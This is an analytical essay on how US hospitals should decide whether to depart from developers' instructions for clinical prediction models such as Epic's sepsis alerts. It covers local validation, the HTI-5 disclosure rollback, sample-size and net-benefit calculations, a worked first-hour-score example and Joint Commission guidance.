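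Suppose a radiologist working alone finds the nodule in 80 of 100 scans that contain one. The tool finds 70, including 12 that the radiologist missed, so together they find 92. If the tool reads first and the radiologist skips any scan it doesn't flag, they will find at most 70, fewer than the radiologist would find alone, even though the software and patients are the same. A hospital may not realise how much a developer's results depend on how the radiologist uses the tool, which is the best reason to follow the specification closely. The drawback is that the developer tested its specification at other hospitals. ESM v1 used the same formula at all nine hospitals in the study by Lyons and colleagues, and it was nearly useless at some of them.

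Those who favour professional judgement can point to medicine, where doctors often prescribe drugs off-label. *Off-label prescribing for allergic diseases in children* describes the practice as "not necessarily wrong", as long as the doctor weighs the alternatives, risks and benefits and gets consent. Several guidelines for treating children recommend off-label drugs without mentioning that the drugs are off-label.

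The strongest argument for this position is that a label covers only the uses for which a developer sought approval, and other uses may work just as well. The American Hospital Association explains in its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) that the FDA's 510(k) process limits how many uses a developer can include in one application, so a developer may have to pay for several applications for the same software. If a sepsis alert is not cleared for maternity wards, the developer may have found a problem there, or it may not have thought another application worth the money.

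Youssef and colleagues (2023) argue for recurring local validation, in which each hospital tests a model on its own patients before using it and at intervals afterwards. The reason, as Van Calster and colleagues (2023) explain in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, is that patients and measurements differ between places and change over time. Five radiology societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand similarly advise evaluating a tool before buying it and monitoring it in use, in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (2024). On this view, a hospital has to test a model even if it follows all the developer's instructions. It also has more freedom to depart from those instructions, but only if its own results support the change.

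The argument for agreeing on changes in advance is that neither the developer nor the deployer knows enough alone. The FDA's change plans already do this in part, but the hospital is not a party to them. The American Hospital Association proposes that developers file detailed monitoring plans when they apply for clearance and, in return, get more uses cleared in one application. *Regulating the Off-Label Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* goes further, calling for binding federal rules alongside state and private regulation and arguing that guidance is too weak.

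Whitney and colleagues reach a related conclusion by comparing three models of ethical responsibility for the off-label use of AI in medical imaging. They prefer a forward-looking model, in which developers, health care organisations, clinicians and patients work together to prevent harm. Unlike the thoracic society, they think banning off-label use entirely would deprive patients of some of its benefits.

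Advance agreement works badly in emergencies. No plan written in 2019 would have covered what to do with a sepsis alert when COVID-19 filled the wards, and Michigan had to decide within weeks.

### What each side knows

The developer knows what data it trained the model on, which tests went badly and what other customers have complained about. A hospital that deploys the model knows what happened to its patients after each score. Each needs some of the other's information to judge a change, and much of it is never shared.

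Developers keep details of their models secret partly to stop competitors from copying them, but secrecy can also hide weak results. Epic showed ESM v1's formula to its customers but not to the public, so outside researchers had little to examine.

For the past two years, a federal rule has required a compromise between informing users and protecting trade secrets. The rule comes from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies the health record software that hospitals need to take part in some Medicare programmes. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), vendors of certified software that offered a predictive tool have had to give the tool's users 31 "source attributes" since January 2025. These include its funding, intended use, known risks, training data, validation results and maintenance plans.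 When ONC finalised the rule in December 2023, Healthcare Dive reported that vendors would have to show this information only to a limited set of identified users. Vendors could also withhold the model's weights, so the rule left most trade secrets alone.

ONC is now withdrawing the requirement. Its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5, appeared on 28 October. From 28 December, vendors will no longer have to provide the source attributes. They will also no longer have to meet certification requirements for managing the risks of their predictive tools, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). ONC had planned to remove 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria, according to the law firm Reed Smith, but removed only 14. It still dropped the disclosure requirement, although Nonalgorithmic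 reports that a large majority of the public comments opposed this.

ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule on discrimination. The first point is probably true, but some commenters pointed out that the most important readers were hospitals' purchasing, safety and governance teams, who decide whether to change a threshold or use an alert on a new ward. The third point is weaker still for tools that the FDA does not review as devices. The rule on discrimination may be the only federal check left on those tools, and it does not require anyone to disclose how accurate a model is.

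Hospitals can still ask for the same information in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A health system with nine hospitals has a fair chance of getting it, but a 25-bed hospital will more likely have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

Deployers also have trouble passing on what they learn. The American Hospital Association notes that the FDA's system for reporting problems with devices has categories for malfunctions, injuries and deaths, but none for dataset shift, a mismatch between a model's training data and the patients it now scores. A hospital that discovers such a mismatch has no obvious way to tell the regulator, and other customers may never hear about it.

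### How many hospitals test their models

Hospitals can validate models locally only if they have the capacity to do so. Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed answers from 2,425 American hospitals to a 2023 survey and found that 65% used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 79% used models from their health record vendor, 61% had tested their models for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias.

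A September 2025 ONC brief adds results for 2024, when 71% of hospitals used predictive models. It also separates hospitals that tested all or most of their models from those that tested only some.

| Hospitals using predictive models that evaluated them | At least some models, 2023 | All or most models, 2023 | At least some models, 2024 | All or most models, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For accuracy | 80% | 63% | 82% | 71% |
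| For bias | 73% | 44% | 74% | 57% |
| After deployment | Not asked | Not asked | 79% | 58% |

The 2023 figures for "all or most models" are probably the right ones to compare, because they are close to those of Nong and colleagues, who used the same survey. On that measure, testing became noticeably more common in one year. But four in ten of these hospitals still did not monitor most of their models after deployment, when dataset shift would appear.

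These figures may overstate how many hospitals evaluate their models. Only about half of hospitals answered the 2024 survey, and although ONC weighted the results, those with well-organised IT departments may still be overrepresented. Hospitals also reported on themselves and could count one quick check as an evaluation. Another 15% answered "don't know" about accuracy, and only about 3% said they had tested none of their models. The survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's IT, so any testing that person didn't know about probably had little influence on how the hospital used its models.

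Resources make a large difference to whether hospitals test or use predictive models. Nong and colleagues found that local testing was more common at hospitals that had high operating margins, belonged to a health system or had built their own models. Many poorer hospitals don't use the models at all. In 2024, 86% of hospitals that belonged to a system used predictive models, compared with 37% of independent ones. Among critical access hospitals, which are very small and far from any other hospital, 50% did.

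The American Hospital Association says that rural, critical access and other safety-net hospitals may lack the staff and money to govern AI and monitor it over time, and that this has kept many of them from deploying AI. The work would be extensive even for imaging alone, where the American College of Radiology's practice parameter for AI covers infrastructure, personnel, processes and governance.

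### Can clinicians' judgement replace testing?

If a hospital can't test a model, it might rely on its doctors' judgement, as it does when they prescribe a drug off-label. Research on off-label prescribing suggests that this works only if the doctors have evidence to base their judgement on. Eguale and colleagues (2016) found more adverse events when doctors prescribed drugs off-label than when they kept to approved uses, mainly when the scientific evidence for the off-label use was weak.

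Other studies of drugs are harder to interpret. *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use* (2025) found that 25% of prescription drug uses in the United States were off-label, and that people with off-label or contraindicated prescriptions were in worse health. But doctors often prescribe drugs off-label after approved ones have failed, so poor health may have led to the prescriptions rather than resulted from them.

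The study also found that 54% of uses were contraindicated, and that only 33% were both for an approved purpose and free of contraindications. About 42% of all uses were therefore for an approved purpose but still contraindicated. Doctors were at least as likely to go against a contraindication when prescribing for an approved purpose (56% of such uses) as when prescribing off-label (48%). A hospital makes the same mistake if it uses ESM v2 for its intended purpose but ignores Epic's rule on first-hour scores.

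Not every study finds that off-label drugs do more harm. *Safety of Off-Label Pharmacological Treatment in Pediatric Neuropsychiatric Disorders* followed 230 patients at an Italian children's hospital and found adverse reactions with 13.0% of off-label prescriptions and 13.4% of the others. However, the odds of a reaction rose with the number of off-label drugs a child took, and were about six times as high for children taking two. This may be because those children were more seriously ill or took more drugs of every kind.

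Off-label use of a prediction model differs from off-label prescribing in two ways. A tablet contains the same drug in every hospital, so a trial in one city is reasonable evidence for a doctor in another. A published study of an off-label use of a model is much weaker support for trying it elsewhere, because the model's performance depends on how each hospital measures and records things. A doctor can also stop a drug if the patient reacts badly, but ward staff don't see when a model fails to raise an alert.

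Software can be tested for a new use more safely than a drug can. Doctors can't find out whether a drug works in children without giving it to some children, but a hospital can run a sepsis model built for adults on its children's ward without showing staff the scores, then compare them with which children developed sepsis. This exposes no patient to a wrong alert, so a hospital has less excuse than a doctor prescribing off-label for relying on judgement alone.

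### Who benefits from a mistake

Whoever decides should also have good reason to get the answer right, but neither developers nor deployers have very good incentives. A developer sells more if its accuracy figures are high, and it usually chooses how to calculate them. Epic's own figures were higher than the independent average for all five models that Patel and colleagues compared. Developers also save money when they have to disclose less. ONC estimates that HTI-5 as a whole will save $1.55 billion, and the EHR Association (2026), the trade body for health record vendors, welcomed many of its changes.

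A hospital that raises an alert threshold sees the benefit immediately, because nurses get fewer interruptions. The harm falls on patients whose deterioration the alert now misses, and the hospital may never connect their outcomes with the new threshold. Hospitals also have an incentive to leave testing to others. The American Hospital Association wants the FDA to set standards for how vendors measure their devices' performance after deployment and report it to users, which would help hospitals that can't measure it themselves. But it also wants decision support tools that don't count as devices exempted. The standards would probably still cover sepsis alerts, which the FDA regards as devices, but not some slower-acting risk scores.

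A Medicare pilot shows why outside checks are useful. The pilot, WISeR, uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance, and its vendors earn part of what Medicare saves when requests are denied. Nonalgorithmic cites records from Texas in which the AI approved 62% of requests and clinicians' reviews raised the total to 84%, so reviewers approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. This doesn't prove that the payments made the AI too strict, because a cautious system that passes every doubtful case to a person would produce the same figures. But the vendors had little reason to look for unjustified refusals themselves, and the figures are public only because Medicare kept records and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued to get them.

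A hospital that builds its own model is both developer and deployer, so it has nobody else to check its results. Half of the hospitals that used predictive models in 2024 had developed at least one themselves. Nong and colleagues found that such hospitals test more, which is encouraging, but the hospitals are testing their own work. Patients have the most to lose from a bad decision by either side, and of the proposals here, only Whitney and colleagues' gives them a part in deciding.

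### Large academic centres

The evidence favours recurring local validation at a large academic centre, which has enough patients to get a clear answer. If 3% of patients have sepsis, 42,303 admissions a year, the number at the urban centre that Brown and colleagues studied, would include about 1,270 cases. If an alert catches 60% of those cases, a year's test would put its sensitivity between roughly 57% and 63%, which is precise enough to compare two thresholds or to notice that the model is getting worse.

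Keeping to the specification without testing would waste this advantage, and relying on clinicians' judgement alone makes even less sense when a hospital can measure the answer. A large centre should still get the developer's agreement before it retrains a model or changes its inputs, because even a very capable data team usually can't see how the developer prepared the training data or what went wrong in earlier versions. The good results from tuned versions of ESM v2 came from hospitals that followed Epic's procedure.

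### Small rural hospitals

A small rural hospital can't measure a sepsis alert's sensitivity precisely from its own patients. The smaller rural hospital in Brown and colleagues' study would have only about 27 cases of sepsis a year. If the alert caught 16 of them, its true sensitivity could be from about 41% to 76%, so the hospital couldn't tell whether the alert caught most cases or missed most of them. If it collected data for several years, it would be averaging over different versions of the model and different patients. A duty to validate every model locally would give such a hospital a lot of work and little useful information.

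The evidence therefore favours keeping to the developer's specification at a small hospital, with any changes agreed in advance. This option is also imperfect, because the developer may never have tested the model on rural patients. It is much safer if the developer or a group of similar hospitals monitors the results. HTI-5 makes such monitoring less likely by ending the federal requirement for vendors to manage the risks of their predictive tools. Some hospitals would like the government to help instead. Olsen (2026) reports in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* that the health sector has asked the federal health department for help evaluating AI tools.

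Belonging to a health system can matter more than being rural. A small hospital in a large system can use the system's data team and bargaining power with vendors, although the system's results will mostly reflect patients at its bigger hospitals. An independent hospital has neither. If its vendor can't show that an alert works at hospitals of similar size with similar patients, the hospital has a reasonable case for not switching it on.

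## What should a deployer check before an override?

A change to a model can be a bad idea even when the hospital has the authority to make it. The procedure below starts with the easiest checks, so that the hospital can reject a bad change before it takes up much staff time or reaches any patients.

1. State the departure and the reason. "Too many alerts" is hard to test, but "surgical nurses get 40 alerts a day and act on two" is not. The statement should also name the instruction the hospital wants to depart from and the patients affected.
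2. Ask whether a permitted setting would do. If a threshold within the developer's range solves the problem, the hospital has nothing to override.
3. Ask the developer why the limit exists. It may reflect a fault, missing evidence or the cost of another FDA application. If the developer won't say, the hospital should assume a fault.
4. Run the change silently, so that mistakes can't reach patients.
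5. Compare the result with both the default setting and usual care. A new threshold can beat the old one while neither helps, because clinicians had already spotted the patients it flags.
6. Check subgroups, since a good average can hide a group for whom the change does harm.
7. Start in one unit, where the people running the test can talk to everyone who gets the alerts.
8. Fix a stopping rule before the first live alert. People who have spent months on a change are poor judges of when to abandon it.
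9. Monitor the alerts and the patients' outcomes, including the outcomes of patients who had no alert.
10. Record who approved the change, on what evidence and until when.

### Why narrowing needs less evidence than widening

A hospital needs less evidence to switch off or restrict a model than to extend it to new patients or decisions. Staff can usually provide care without an alert, but extending alerts to new patients exposes them to errors that nobody has measured. Evidence about restricting a model is also easier to get. A hospital that wants to raise an alert threshold can use its existing scores to identify which past patients would have lost their alerts, but it has to collect new data to find out how the model performs on a new ward.

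Withdrawing an alert can also harm patients. At MetroHealth, emergency patients got antibiotics sooner when staff could see the alerts, so switching them off would presumably cause delays. Some hospitals may also have dropped an older check when they adopted the alert, so they couldn't simply return to their previous form of care.

The objection is right, but it only shows that a deployer needs some evidence before narrowing a system's use. Before switching an alert off, a hospital should find out what staff did before they had it, make sure they can do that again, and set a date to review the decision. It should require more evidence for switching the alert off if there is good reason to think the alert helps. In April 2020, nobody had good evidence that ESM v1 helped Michigan's patients, so the hospital could reasonably act on its nurses' complaints within weeks.

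Permanently raising a model's alert threshold may deserve more scrutiny than switching the model off for a month. Ward staff know when the alerts have stopped and can watch patients more closely, but they won't notice a single missing alert that would have appeared at the old threshold.

### How many cases a local test needs

The usual rule of thumb is to validate a model on at least 100 events, and ideally 200 or more, where an event is a patient who has or develops the condition. The rule comes from studies such as *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015), which tested six published models on samples of different sizes drawn repeatedly from a large dataset. If 2% of encounters involve sepsis, 100 events require 100 / 0.02 = 5,000 encounters.

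The table shows how precise such a test would be for a model with an AUROC of 0.85 and a sensitivity of 60%. The last column gives the ratio of observed to predicted cases for a model whose predicted total is exactly right. Each range is a 95% confidence interval.

| Encounters | Sepsis cases | AUROC | Sensitivity | Observed / predicted cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 100 | 0.81 to 0.89 | 50% to 70% | 0.82 to 1.21 |
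| 10,000 | 200 | 0.82 to 0.88 | 53% to 67% | 0.87 to 1.15 |
| 50,000 | 1,000 | 0.84 to 0.86 | 57% to 63% | 0.94 to 1.06 |

A hundred cases are enough to distinguish a good model from a useless one, but too few to establish whether an alert catches half of septic patients or two-thirds.

Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, call the rule only a starting point, because precision also depends on the model and the patients. For a model that predicts which COVID-19 inpatients will deteriorate, they calculated that a new test would need 949 patients, including 408 who deteriorate, mainly to measure calibration. With only 100 events, simulated tests of a perfectly calibrated model gave observed risks that differed from one another by 20 to 25 percentage points over most of the range. A hospital that saw such a result could easily change a model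 that needed no correction. The sample size calculation does not cover revising a model.

Newer methods tie the sample size more closely to the question. *A note on closed-form solutions for estimating sample size* (2026) gives a direct formula for the number of patients needed to measure an AUROC precisely, which previously required a computer search. At 2% incidence, measuring an AUROC of 0.85 to within 0.05 requires about 2,950 encounters, including 59 cases. Measuring a sensitivity of 60% to within five percentage points requires about 370 cases, or over 18,000 encounters. *powerROC* (2025) is a free web tool for comparing the AUROCs of two models. A hospital could use it to test its altered version against the default.

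Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*, base the size of a test on the decision it is meant to inform, which is whether to use the model, treat everyone or treat no one. Their method accounts for uncertainty in earlier results and calculates how many patients a study needs for a 90% chance of picking the best option. For the same COVID-19 model, this required 306 patients, compared with 1,181 for a 90% chance of measuring the calibration slope precisely. They chose 522, because increasing the sample to 1,181 would have added only 8.8% to the expected gain. These numbers do not apply to sepsis, which is far rarer than deterioration was among those patients (43%), but a hospital that only has to choose between the options may need a smaller test than one that needs precise risk estimates.

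Whatever the method, the hospital should count only cases among the patients the change affects. Subgroups can have too few cases even when the total is large. Tuttle and colleagues' study included 1,049 sepsis cases from 11 weeks at three hospitals, but only 77 were in Black patients and 54 in patients under 34. The alert caught 35% of cases in the under-34s, compared with 62% overall. A hospital that compared only AUROCs would have missed this lower sensitivity, because the under-34s' AUROC was 0.87, slightly above the overall figure. With only 54 cases, the true sensitivity in that group could be anywhere from about 24% to 49%.

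### Is the alert worth acting on?

A hospital with precise accuracy figures still has to decide whether the true alerts are worth the false ones. Net benefit combines the two:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

TP is the number of patients with a true alert, FP is the number with a false one, n is the total number of patients, and t is the risk at which acting becomes worthwhile. If a nurse's check is worth the time for a patient with a 5% risk of sepsis but not for one with a 4% risk, then t is 5%. Then t/(1 − t) is 1/19, so 19 false alarms cancel out one true alert. The value of t depends on the action and is separate from the alert threshold, since ESM v2 scores are not probabilities.

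At the University of Michigan, Wong and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.83 for ESM v2. Sepsis was present in 4.1% of the encounters they analysed, so these rates imply about 25 true alerts and 163 false ones per 1,000 encounters.

| Risk at which acting becomes worthwhile (t) | Act on alerts | Act on every patient | Act on no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.023 | +0.031 | 0 |
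| 5% | +0.016 | −0.009 | 0 |
| 15% | −0.004 | −0.128 | 0 |

At a t of 5%, the alert is worth as much as finding 16 septic patients per 1,000 encounters with no false alarms. At 15%, acting on the alert does more harm than good. Harm begins to outweigh benefit at about 13%, which is the alert's PPV. The average flagged patient has a 13% risk, so if an action is worthwhile only above 15%, staff should not take it for every alert.

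The same alert can therefore justify a quick check by a nurse but not an automatic order for antibiotics. A hospital can make a useful model harmful just by changing what staff do after an alert. If an action is worthwhile even when a patient's risk is below about 2%, the hospital should skip the alert and do it for everyone.

Net benefit can overstate an alert's value because it compares the alert with acting on no one, whereas under usual care clinicians already act on some patients. Suppose, as an invented example, that clinicians would have acted just as quickly without the alert for half of the patients it correctly flagged. Only the other half should count as true alerts, and the net benefit at a 5% threshold falls from +0.016 to +0.004. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *AI Governance* similarly advises health systems to focus less on a model's accuracy in isolation and more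 on what it does for patients.

### A worked decision: first-hour sepsis scores

Suppose a hospital wants to override Epic's rule against using unstable first-hour ESM v2 scores for patients with no blood count yet. The hospital's figures are invented. It sees 50,000 adults a year, and 1,000 of them (2%) have sepsis. One-fifth of those 1,000 meet the sepsis criteria within the first hour and without a blood count, the same share as at MetroHealth.

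The hospital's stated reason is that the model has no usable score for 200 septic patients a year. Getting blood counts back faster would help without an override, so the hospital should try that first. Suppose, though, that the laboratory is already as fast as it can be.

Next, the hospital asks Epic how variable the scores are, in which patients, and whether the problem also affects locally tuned versions. Suppose Epic replies that scores often jump when the blood count arrives, but that it has never checked whether very high first-hour scores are reliable. The hospital can then test whether they are. If Epic instead replies that high scores are the least reliable, the hospital should probably stop there.

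A silent run may take little extra work here. The model already calculates these scores, so if the hospital has stored them, it can use past records. It needs 100 first-hour cases, which takes 25,000 encounters, or six months' worth. A test on 5,000 encounters would include enough sepsis cases overall to meet the rule of thumb, but only 20 first-hour cases.

The hospital should expect many false alarms. In the silent run by Tuttle and colleagues, 13.6% of predictions in the first two hours reached the alert threshold, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later in the stay. First-hour alerts would therefore arrive when staff are already getting the most alerts.

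Suppose 20,000 of the 25,000 patients had no blood count in the first hour, including all 100 first-hour sepsis cases. The table leaves out patients who became septic later, because the ordinary alert can still flag them. The balance is net benefit multiplied by the number of patients, so it is measured in true alerts. It counts only septic patients whom staff weren't already treating.

| Invented results | Discard the scores (default) | Use them at the usual threshold | Use them at a higher threshold |
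|---|---|---|---|
| Septic patients flagged | 0 | 50 | 30 |
| Flagged before staff had begun treatment | 0 | 20 | 15 |
| False alerts | 0 | 1,900 | 190 |
| Balance if t is 5% | 0 | −80 | +5 |
| Balance if t is 2% | 0 | −19 | +11 |

The usual threshold clearly fails. The higher threshold looks slightly better than the default if each alert leads to a full sepsis check with a t of 5%. But chance could easily have produced anywhere from 8 to 25 patients instead of 15, so the true balance could be anywhere from −2 to +15, which is a weak case for ignoring a developer's warning.

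The hospital could strengthen its case by using a high first-hour score just to move a patient to the front of the queue for a blood test. The unstable score would then affect only the order of the tests, and staff would wait for a score that Epic considers usable before making any decision about sepsis. A blood test costs less than a full check but also does less for the patient, so its t is not necessarily lower. If staff set t at 2%, the balance is +11 and stays positive across the range that chance could explain.

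With only 100 sepsis cases, the hospital can't measure sensitivity in every subgroup. But it has thousands of patients without sepsis, so it can measure false alarms. It can also check whether some groups wait longer for a blood count. If patients who don't speak English wait longer, for example, more of their scores will be unreliable.

The hospital then tries the change in one of its two emergency departments, where it expects about four alerts a week. In the silent run, 30 of 220 alerts, or 14%, were for patients with first-hour sepsis. The stopping rule ends the trial if fewer than 5 of the first 100 alerts are correct. This will almost never happen by chance if the true share is still 14%, but will happen about four times in five if the share has fallen to 3%. A hundred alerts will take roughly six months, so the hospital also needs a faster rule, such as stopping if there are more than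 15 alerts in a week.

During the trial, the hospital should monitor how long septic patients without an early alert wait for antibiotics. A longer wait could mean that nurses have started to treat a low score as reassurance, or that other patients are getting blood tests ahead of these patients. The second department, where the scores stay hidden, provides a comparison undistorted by the response to alerts. The hospital should repeat the silent test after each update from Epic.

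The record should include the model version, Epic's reply, the results of the silent testing, an expiry date and the names of the people who approved the trial. If a patient is harmed, the hospital will need this record to explain why it went ahead. A lawyer could also use the record to show that the hospital knew about Epic's warning, but Epic's documentation would show that anyway.

### The Joint Commission's guidance and certification

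*The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* has given American hospitals official advice on this kind of work since September 2025. It was written by the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems, technology companies and patient groups. It has seven elements: governance, patient privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and training.

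Several of the guidance's recommendations match the procedure above. Hospitals should ask vendors how they tested a tool for its intended use, what its known limitations are, and whether they will tune or validate it on a representative local sample. Hospitals should also check for bias before and after deployment, and monitor tools more often if they inform clinical decisions. The guidance goes beyond the procedure by recommending that hospitals report safety events confidentially to an independent organisation, so that others can learn from them, and tell patients, when appropriate, that AI directly affects their care.

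But the guidance is mainly about adopting a tool, not departing from its instructions. It specifies no sample size, silent run or stopping rule, and does not distinguish between narrowing a tool's use and widening it. A hospital could follow all seven elements and still approve the first-hour scores after a test with 20 relevant cases. An earlier guide from CHAI (2024) comes closer on one point, as it includes a pilot stage before wider deployment and then an audit of whether to maintain, refine or retire the system.

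CHAI (2026) followed the guidance with governance playbooks on 27 May, and the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification in early June. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* reports that the certification covers an organisation's governance, data management, bias reduction, monitoring and training, but does not validate individual AI products. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey health system, announced in July that it was the first to be certified.

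The simple requirement to keep a registry of AI products and track changes to them may be the most useful one for overrides. Ken Grubbs of the Joint Commission told Healthcare Dive that organisations need some type of registry and must track changes, and a hospital that does this will at least know which of its models it has altered. The Joint Commission deliberately left most of the details open so that small hospitals could take part. Grubbs's colleague William Walders said that at some of them, the chief operating officer also fixes the boiler. That flexibility is reasonable, but it makes certification weak evidence that a hospital tested any particular override well.

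In *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026) question whether thousands of hospitals should each do this work separately. Nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and many could not carry out an independent bias audit. Hospitals can rely on state licensing instead of assessing every doctor's competence from scratch, but AI has no equivalent licensing agency. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) has proposed a network of private laboratories to vet algorithms. The Trump administration opposes the idea, and critics worry that CHAI could entrench the dominant vendors because so many of its members come from industry.

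Central testing would save a lot of duplicated effort. A single testing laboratory could have told every hospital that first-hour scores are unstable. Hospitals would still need to do some local testing, though much less of it, because the number of patients affected depends on how quickly each hospital's own laboratory returns a blood count, which central testing could not have measured.

### Does this kind of governance improve outcomes?

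The case for this kind of governance is based mostly on reasoning. Joint Commission and CHAI list improved patient outcomes among the benefits of following their guidance, but cite no study that measured those outcomes. The certification has existed only since June 2026, so it is too early to know whether it has any effect on patients.

The indirect evidence is more encouraging. Local tests have repeatedly found problems that the developer's figures did not show, including the cases ESM v1 missed at Michigan and the very different thresholds that hospitals need for ESM v2. But finding a problem helps patients only if the hospital then makes a better decision. The studies at Stanford and MetroHealth tested how an alert and the response to it affected patients, but did not test the hospital's process for approving them.

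Comparing certified hospitals with others would not answer the question, because hospitals with money and good data teams are more likely to seek certification and may have better outcomes anyway. A health system could get a better answer by introducing the procedure at its hospitals in random order and comparing those that have it with those still waiting. It would need good records of what its AI tools do, but Duke University (2026) describes gaps in how health care organisations track and monitor clinical AI tools.
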